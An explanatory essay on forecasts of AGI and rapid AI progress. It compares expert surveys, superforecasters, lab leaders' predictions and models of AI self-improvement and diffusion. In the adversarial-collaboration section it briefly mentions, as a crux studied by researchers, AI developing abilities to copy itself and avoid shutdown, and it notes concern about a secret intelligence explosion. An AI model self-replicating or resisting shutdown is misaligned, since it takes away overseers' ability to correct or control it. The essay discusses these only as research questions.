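*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used almost the same scenarios but asked for probabilities. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match in 2030. On average, economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

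The wording alone could explain why this is lower than LEAP's 23%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and who expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 14% to choose it if it doesn't, should answer LEAP's question with 23%. But the two studies also surveyed different people at different times, so this calculation does not show that LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

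A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. They were also an unusual group, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts of all kinds who were invited finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference, but weighting can't correct for a special interest in AI among those who took part.

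Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the American economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. These are the economists' median forecasts.

| | All futures | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

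Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. In the rapid scenario, it falls to 55%. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population.

The growth forecasts for rapid AI progress are modest for a world in which AI outdoes people at most mental and physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, many economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of power and chips. The economists were also much less certain about growth in this scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% a year in the late 2040s. AI experts expected 5.3%, but no group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers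 on AI have discussed.

Some economists gave forecasts that contradicted each other. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks growth would then be equally likely to fall above or below 8%. The overall chance of growth above 8% must be at least 15%, so the same economist can't consistently give growth above 5% only a 10% chance. Karger and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, even after inviting people to revise them. People who had just estimated the effects of rapid progress apparently forgot to allow for it in their overall forecast, which is the reverse of quoting a conditional risk as the overall risk.

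### When experts expect AGI

LEAP asked about the long term again in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. This forecast avoids the earlier problem because it gives the probability of a definite result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if AGI arrives this century, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

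Both medians leave out the futures in which AGI does not arrive by 2100. To include them, one can multiply by 80%.

| | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Counting all futures |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The date by which AGI is 50% likely, counting all futures, is therefore in the late 2050s rather than 2050. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it is the better one for comparing the panel with a forecaster who gives a plain median.

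Panel members had raised their expectations of AI since the previous summer. Both surveys asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 to 7.89. These figures cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so the increases are not due to a change in who answered, a problem noted in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026).

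### Forecasts from the laboratories

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that he expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly at the lower end.

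By October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Legg, Hassabis and LEAP mean different things by AGI. Legg's minimal version is an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. This is a lower standard than LEAP's, which requires AI to beat most professionals in every desk job, so Legg and the panel could disagree less than their dates suggest. Hassabis means a system with all of humanity's cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. Few professionals would pass that test, so an easier definition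 can't explain why he expects AGI two decades or more before LEAP's median expert does. LEAP also requires that the product be on sale at a limited price and that a majority of panellists agree it qualifies. These conditions could add a few years but are unlikely to add twenty.

Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress, choose when to make predictions, and seldom say what would prove them wrong. Checking their past forecasts helps in weighing these considerations.

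### How earlier forecasts have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated long-term dangers and answered questions about the next few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 short-term questions that have been settled. Respondents, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than they expected on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

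Tournament participants also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030 and about a 20% chance by 2050. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters' answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The definitions and the people differ, but this is a large change in four years for forecasters chosen for their accuracy.

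In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared more recent forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

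Some of the misses were large. The table combines outcomes from Todd and the institute with forecasts from LEAP and its superforecasters. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, six of which were unsolved at the time of LEAP's survey.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
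| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 (median expert) | AI apparently solved one in September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

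In a separate survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Not every forecast was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on another group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, compared with an actual result of 40.7%. The group was also nearly right about a test of AI research skills, but it underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment, as Todd acknowledges. They underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects.

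Todd's judgement of company leaders is the least secure part of his comparison. LEAP's panellists answered fixed questions with numbers, but leaders make loose statements, so scoring them requires deciding which ones count. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was substantially wrong. Todd also has an interest in the result, since critics had said his own 2025 article on AGI repeated company hype. But the large forecasting errors in mathematics do not depend on his judgement, and they are all in the same direction.

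Todd's own LEAP forecasts show how hard it is to judge an individual on a short record. Three of the five outcomes he lists fell within his ranges, and the other two were higher. LEAP's early surveys asked for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and half of all outcomes should fall outside that range for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If Todd's ranges used the same percentiles, he should expect about two misses in five, and two misses would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

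A good record on other subjects does not settle whom to believe about AI either. Murphy and colleagues checked whether members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies gave different answers about AI. Past accuracy correlated only weakly with their answers, with coefficients between −0.2 and 0.27. The more accurate people tended to expect slower progress on questions such as AI drug discovery, but higher investment in AI.

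### What 18 months can say about the long term

AGI by LEAP's definition had not arrived by late 2026, as almost everyone expected. If one forecaster had given it a 5% chance of arriving by then and another 1%, they would have expected its absence with 95% and 99% probability, so its absence is only weak evidence for one forecast over the other. Recent results can favour early dates over late ones only indirectly, through milestones that should come sooner if AGI is near.

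How much these surprises favour early dates depends on how closely the milestones are related. Suppose someone gave the fast scenario a 20% chance in early 2025, and that a surprising jump in a mathematics score is twice as likely if the scenario is coming as otherwise. The jump raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability to 33%. Six such surprises, treated as separate pieces of evidence, would raise it to 94%. But the surprises had common causes, because the same few companies, with similar models and growing amounts of computing power, produced the test scores, the longer software tasks and the revenue. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow mainly because he did not know whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last. If six forecasts fail because of one mistaken assumption about the trend, the failures should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

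The results are also more relevant to some parts of the fast scenario than to others. A computer or an expert can check the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas the scenario needs AI that can choose research projects and speed up its own development. Success in mathematics makes such AI more likely, but an analyst still has to judge by how much. There has been almost no opportunity to test whether economists are right to expect a long delay between capable AI and economic growth.

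It would also be a mistake to shift every current forecast by the size of the forecasters' past error. Superforecasters predicted the slowest progress of any group in Todd's comparison, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with the experts' 2030, and their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They have already corrected for at least part of their mistake, so making their dates even earlier may count the same evidence twice.

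Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders has the opposite weakness, because it comes from predictions about the near future. Applying it to Hassabis's two to three years would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. But the rule rests on an 18-month record in which promises about the next six months took up to three times as long as promised, and that record doesn't show that promises about the next three years slip by the same factor.

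## Why do forecasters disagree about the fast scenario?

Company leaders expect AGI within a few years, while LEAP's median expert expects it around the middle of the century. Part of that gap exists because they are answering different questions. The rest reflects real disagreement about whether AI can speed up its own development without more computing power, how far past trends will continue, and how quickly new technology spreads. They also differ in how much they trust history over a theory of how AI improves.

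### Same words, different events

Forecasters give dates for different events. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander gives 2034 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, but for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives about 2045 in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His date is for the full automation of remote work, which requires AI to be doing the jobs, not just able to do them.

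Alexander estimates that last step separately, with a median of ten more years before AI does even half of knowledge work. Adding his two medians gives 2044, which is only a rough guide but suggests that he and Erdil expect more similar futures than their headline dates imply. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Kokotajlo's definition requires a more capable AI than Alexander's, yet he expects it to be met four years sooner.

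Ajeya Cotra, who published a widely read AGI forecast in 2020, points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for a less capable system. This also lengthens the takeoff they expect between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose two people expect the same AI systems in every future year, with superintelligence in 2035. If one calls a 2027 system AGI and the other reserves the term for a better system in 2033, they will report takeoffs of eight years and two years, although they disagree only about the definition of AGI.

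People can also quote different parts of the same distribution. Ord's forecast, for example, supports saying both that transformative AI could come in three years and that it will probably take more than ten. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all estimated in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their distributions had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

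Agreement between forecasts can also be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP members often gave similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Some saw a bubble, while others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenue.

### The same AGI date, followed by different futures

Cotra suspects that, among people who worry little about AI, many now give early dates for AGI but very late dates for AI transforming the world. To make this gap clear, she imagines that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology. She then asks how much progress these fields would make in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

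On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months or even days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI's self-improvement also requires machines to take over the physical work of producing AI. Change is therefore more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect neither, because they think automated science would speed up research modestly or merely stop it from slowing down.

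If a six-month lead in AI is worth centuries of weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on all the others, whereas a lead worth seven or eight months would be an ordinary advantage. Cotra thinks this has always been the central disagreement about AI risk. Her question is hard for some people to answer, because those who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect science to be automated well after 2028.

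### Whether research can outrun computing power

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, and they think much of the resulting feedback loop can run on chips a company already owns. An early step in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding part of research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing them, although Lifland and a colleague expected the first such system to have at least the judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company.

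Erdil doubts almost every step of this. A researcher's job is messy, so he does not expect AI to automate it much sooner than other remote work. He also does not expect AI to do the job very quickly. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step online research. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI takes on tasks that human brains do well. He thinks progress depends on experiments and data as well as thought. Most important software advances seem to work only at large scale, so a company that stopped adding computing power could not count on finding more.

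A simple formula shows why this matters. Let a be the share of research time that people spend on thinking and coding, k the factor by which AI speeds up that work, and e the factor by which better judgement reduces the number of experiments. Then

speed-up = 1 / (a/k + (1 − a)/e).

Suppose, with invented figures, that thinking and coding take 80% of research time and waiting for experiments takes 20%. AI that did the thinking and coding 30 times as fast as people would make research only 4.4 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times as fast. If AI worked five times as fast as people, which is closer to what Erdil expects, research would go 2.8 times as fast. But if the AI that was 30 times as fast also chose experiments so well that it needed only a fifth as many, research would go 15 times as fast.

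*AI 2027* already allows for the shortage of experiments, so 200,000 superhuman coders raise its multiplier only to 4. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about e, the extent to which good judgement can replace computing power. Alexander calls self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, because nobody knows whether research might fizzle out or become explosive when talent is far more plentiful than computing power. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he cannot fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that limited computing power won't slow the improvement of algorithms.

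Erdil isn't certain either, and says his objections are not very strong. He gives a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, algorithms improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI computing power no more than doubles. If his objections fail, he puts the chance at about 50%. Assuming this speed-up cannot happen if they hold, his figures imply about a 20% chance that they fail.

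He does expect explosive growth eventually, but not until AI has automated much of the economy, because he thinks only a fast-growing economy can supply enough chips and data to sustain it. On the fast view, explosive growth starts before that automation.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor reach a slow forecast for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. The essay barely mentions self-improvement because, as they explain in their newsletter of the same name, they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, so AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

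By July 2026 that concession had become part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improvement. He still denied that anything a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But if self-improvement could overturn the framework, the dispute about experiments and computing power matters to his view as well.

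### How far to extend a trend

Fast forecasts rely heavily on a trend published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it, and reports that the length of task AI can handle had grown exponentially for six years. If the trend lasted until the end of the decade, AI would be able to carry out month-long projects on its own.

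A slight bend in such a trend can shift the forecast date by years. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person 80 minutes, and the first doubling of that length takes seven months. After seven doublings, it can do tasks that take about 170 hours, roughly a working month.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach month-long tasks |
|---|---|
| As long as the one before | 4 years |
| 10% less time than the one before | 3 years |
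| 10% more time than the one before | 5½ years |

In the middle row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. A curve of that shape gives an early date for AGI almost regardless of the task length AGI is required to handle, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has to justify its shape as well as the data.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives a reason the trend might accelerate. A month's programming is easier to divide among several people working at once than a day's, which involves many small decisions that one person can make most quickly alone. AI that handles the parts reliably and coordinates its own copies might therefore move from day-long to month-long tasks faster than it moved from hour-long to day-long ones. Alexander, however, thinks a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects.

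Erdil asks why anyone should extend this trend rather than another. No test measures how close AI is to automating all remote work, and extending the trend in labour's share of the American economy gives a date a century or more away. He prefers to measure AI's economic importance by the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. People in jobs that can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, he estimates, $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, its annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

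He settles on a middle case, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% at each doubling. If the first of seven doublings took a year, all seven would take 26 years in total. He cites the internet industry as a precedent, since its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold.

Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue at least doubled every year for eight years. At the time, the whole industry was earning perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $100 billion. Growth has so far been faster than he expected, but internet companies also sustained their growth rates for a decade.

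Erdil's second calculation also gives a date about 20 years away. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about 1/2,500 of the computing power he attributes to the world's brains. If prices keep falling and annual spending reaches $10 trillion, data centres could have ten times the brains' computing power in 20 years. This may be a reasonable guide to remote work in general, but it is a poor guide to AI research, because a company needs far less computation to replace a few thousand researchers than to replace the world's office workers.

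### From the laboratory to the economy

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how a technical advance affects society in four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. A company can now release a product to hundreds of millions of people at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this speeds up the last stage much.

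Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. They also cite an American survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. But they note that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. The barrier there was an inconvenient menu, which the company could remove quickly, while hospital rules and malpractice law will take longer to change.

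The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful, and that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. AGI could also do much of the work needed to adopt it, from connecting itself to a firm's systems to training the staff. He thinks regulation is the best reason to expect slower adoption, though he estimates that it delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

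Slow diffusion would not by itself prevent the fast scenario. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain both builds the AI and is its first user, so its research does not depend on institutions such as hospitals changing their procedures. Alexander's forecasts combine fast progress in capabilities with slower diffusion. He expects AI to take about four years to get from AGI to obvious superiority over the top geniuses in most fields, but allows ten years for half of knowledge work to pass to AI.

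Slow diffusion would hold AI itself back only if AI had to learn from use in the real world, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that it does. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly with the other side, they hold that strong AGI will need feedback from the world, which will limit its pace, and that it will not emerge in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. The survey of doctors is therefore useful evidence about jobs and economic growth but weak evidence about superintelligence. Better evidence would be an important skill that AI companies could not improve until many customers had used their products.

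Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still maintain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. The piece, which announces a new research organisation, also lists self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

### History or mechanism

Some of these disputes arise because forecasters use different starting points. Narayanan and Kapoor start with the history of other general-purpose technologies, while Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a model of how AI improves and work out what it implies.

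The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) shows that models of this kind have an uneven record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the brain performs and predicted AGI for 2010, when he thought computers would match it. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the brain, and gave a median of 2050. Kurzweil and Legg's date looks good at present, but similar methods have produced dates up to 40 years apart, so that may be luck.

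A forecast based on history also depends on which history the forecaster chooses. Major technologies have usually taken decades to change the economy, but over longer periods the pace of invention has increased enormously. Alexander points out that people discovered more technology in the past year than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC.

Even people who agree about both the model and the history can reach very different estimates. Suppose a model of self-improvement gives the fast scenario a 60% chance, and the record of past technologies gives it 2%. Someone who gives 80% weight to the model and 20% to the record will estimate 48%, while someone who reverses those weights will estimate 14%. New evidence may not bring them closer. If a discovery about AI research raised the model's figure to 80%, their estimates would become 64% and 18%. To narrow the gap, they would need evidence about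 which method forecasts better.

Such evidence is scarce, partly because the slow side makes few dated predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, asked by people from the *AI 2027* side what 2027 would look like, replied that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the other side's worldview. But they have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments could test the first prediction.

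### Locating the disagreement with conditional questions

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked participants how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast, and how their answer would change if AI first passed various tests of research ability by 2027.

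They measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. If computing power doubles and algorithms come to need half as much of it, effective compute grows fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. By *AI 2027*'s arithmetic, a threefold speed-up corresponds to an R&D multiplier of about 5, which OpenBrain passes between March and June 2027.

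The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. This suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that milestone, and much less about how research would then speed up. For example, a superforecaster would arrive at 8% by assuming a one-in-three chance that AI reaches the milestone, an 18% chance of a speed-up if it does, and a 3% chance if it doesn't.

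Both groups thought a threefold speed-up unlikely even once AI had overtaken human researchers. The deadline may explain much of this. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so if AI reached that milestone during 2027, most of the speed-up would come too late to count. The forecasts may therefore be weaker support for Erdil's view of bottlenecks than they seem.

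Other milestones were less useful. Good scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would have given neither group much new information, since many participants already expected them. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold speed-up would be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

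The groups disagreed more about what faster progress would do to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, so the gap remained. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects even if AGI had arrived. Cotra describes this same disagreement, in which people may agree on when a milestone will be reached but not on what happens afterwards.

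With so few participants, a single answer could have noticeably moved some of these medians. The eight experts were also unrepresentative of people who work on AI, and METR treats the findings only as suggestive.

### An eight-week attempt to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a more ambitious project on AI risk, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in spring 2023 they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

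The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate had little to do with even these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

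Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

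Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the value of a good crux with an example that also helps explain why the effect is small. Someone who puts the risk at 25% would lower that estimate to 6.2% if a certain event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. But this person gives the event only a 20% chance, so by their own estimate there is an 80% chance that they will end up slightly more worried.

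The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or visibly seek power. Short-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although they take up much of the public debate.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group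 started from the many species of large mammal that died out after humans arrived.

The project dealt with catastrophe, which depends on alignment and human responses as well as the speed of research, so its small effect does not show that people can't settle disputes about speed alone. The institute had also chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with less extreme views might have changed them more.

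### What both sides accepted in 2025

Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, held to find strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with him until it represented all their views. The magazine Asterisk published it that November.

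The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, and that when it automates one part of a job or of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck. Both also agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, nothing about it will be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would in that case have failed or stopped being useful.

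They also agreed on much of the policy. Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it control of critical systems. Companies should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. Governments need enough expertise to follow the technology and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which all six authors consider dangerous whether or not they expect one.

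Some of the group's expectations for 2029 rule out more than others. No one in the group would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of that year, but they would not be proved wrong if it could. Their firmer expectations were that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, that the world at the start of that year would look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

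Within a year, results in mathematics cast doubt on the expectation about science. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in autumn 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. Someone could still defend the prediction by saying that the problems already existed, or that mathematics is not science, but then the prediction ruled out much less than it seemed to.

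The date for strong AGI also looks less certain. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had accepted it "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. A year later, Lifland's team expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Neither forecast shows that the expected date was wrong, and AI could surpass human researchers without being strong AGI.

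When a prediction that both sides shared turns out wrong, the outcome can still favour one of them. Suppose Kokotajlo had given AI a 40% chance of discovering new science by early 2029, and Narayanan had given it 5%. Both could have agreed that it probably wouldn't happen, but the discovery would be eight times as likely on Kokotajlo's view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a technical breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their thesis, because it concerns how slowly AI affects society. That is a fair defence of their claims about jobs and institutions, but the prediction about science was about what AI can do.

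## How has new evidence changed the odds of the AI 2027 scenario?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for automated AI research later once and then earlier three times. The last move rests mainly on one report about one company. That report supports the pace of research in *AI 2027* so far, but offers almost no support for the rest of the story.

### Four revisions in a year

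The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates. In November the team focused on a harder milestone than before, so the table gives the August dates for both milestones.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, defined as above | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
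| August 2026 | Automated coder, defined as above | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, working without AI | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, defined as above | 2027 | 2027 |

In August Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in late 2027, and three months later he expected a superhuman researcher in the same year. Comparing only the years misses most of this change because the two forecasts are for different milestones.

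When the team lengthened its forecasts in December 2025, Kokotajlo said that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (The Independent). By April he had shortened his forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can handle. New models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

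Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thinks an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from one-year to three-year tasks takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so this change of judgement may account for about a third of his shift.

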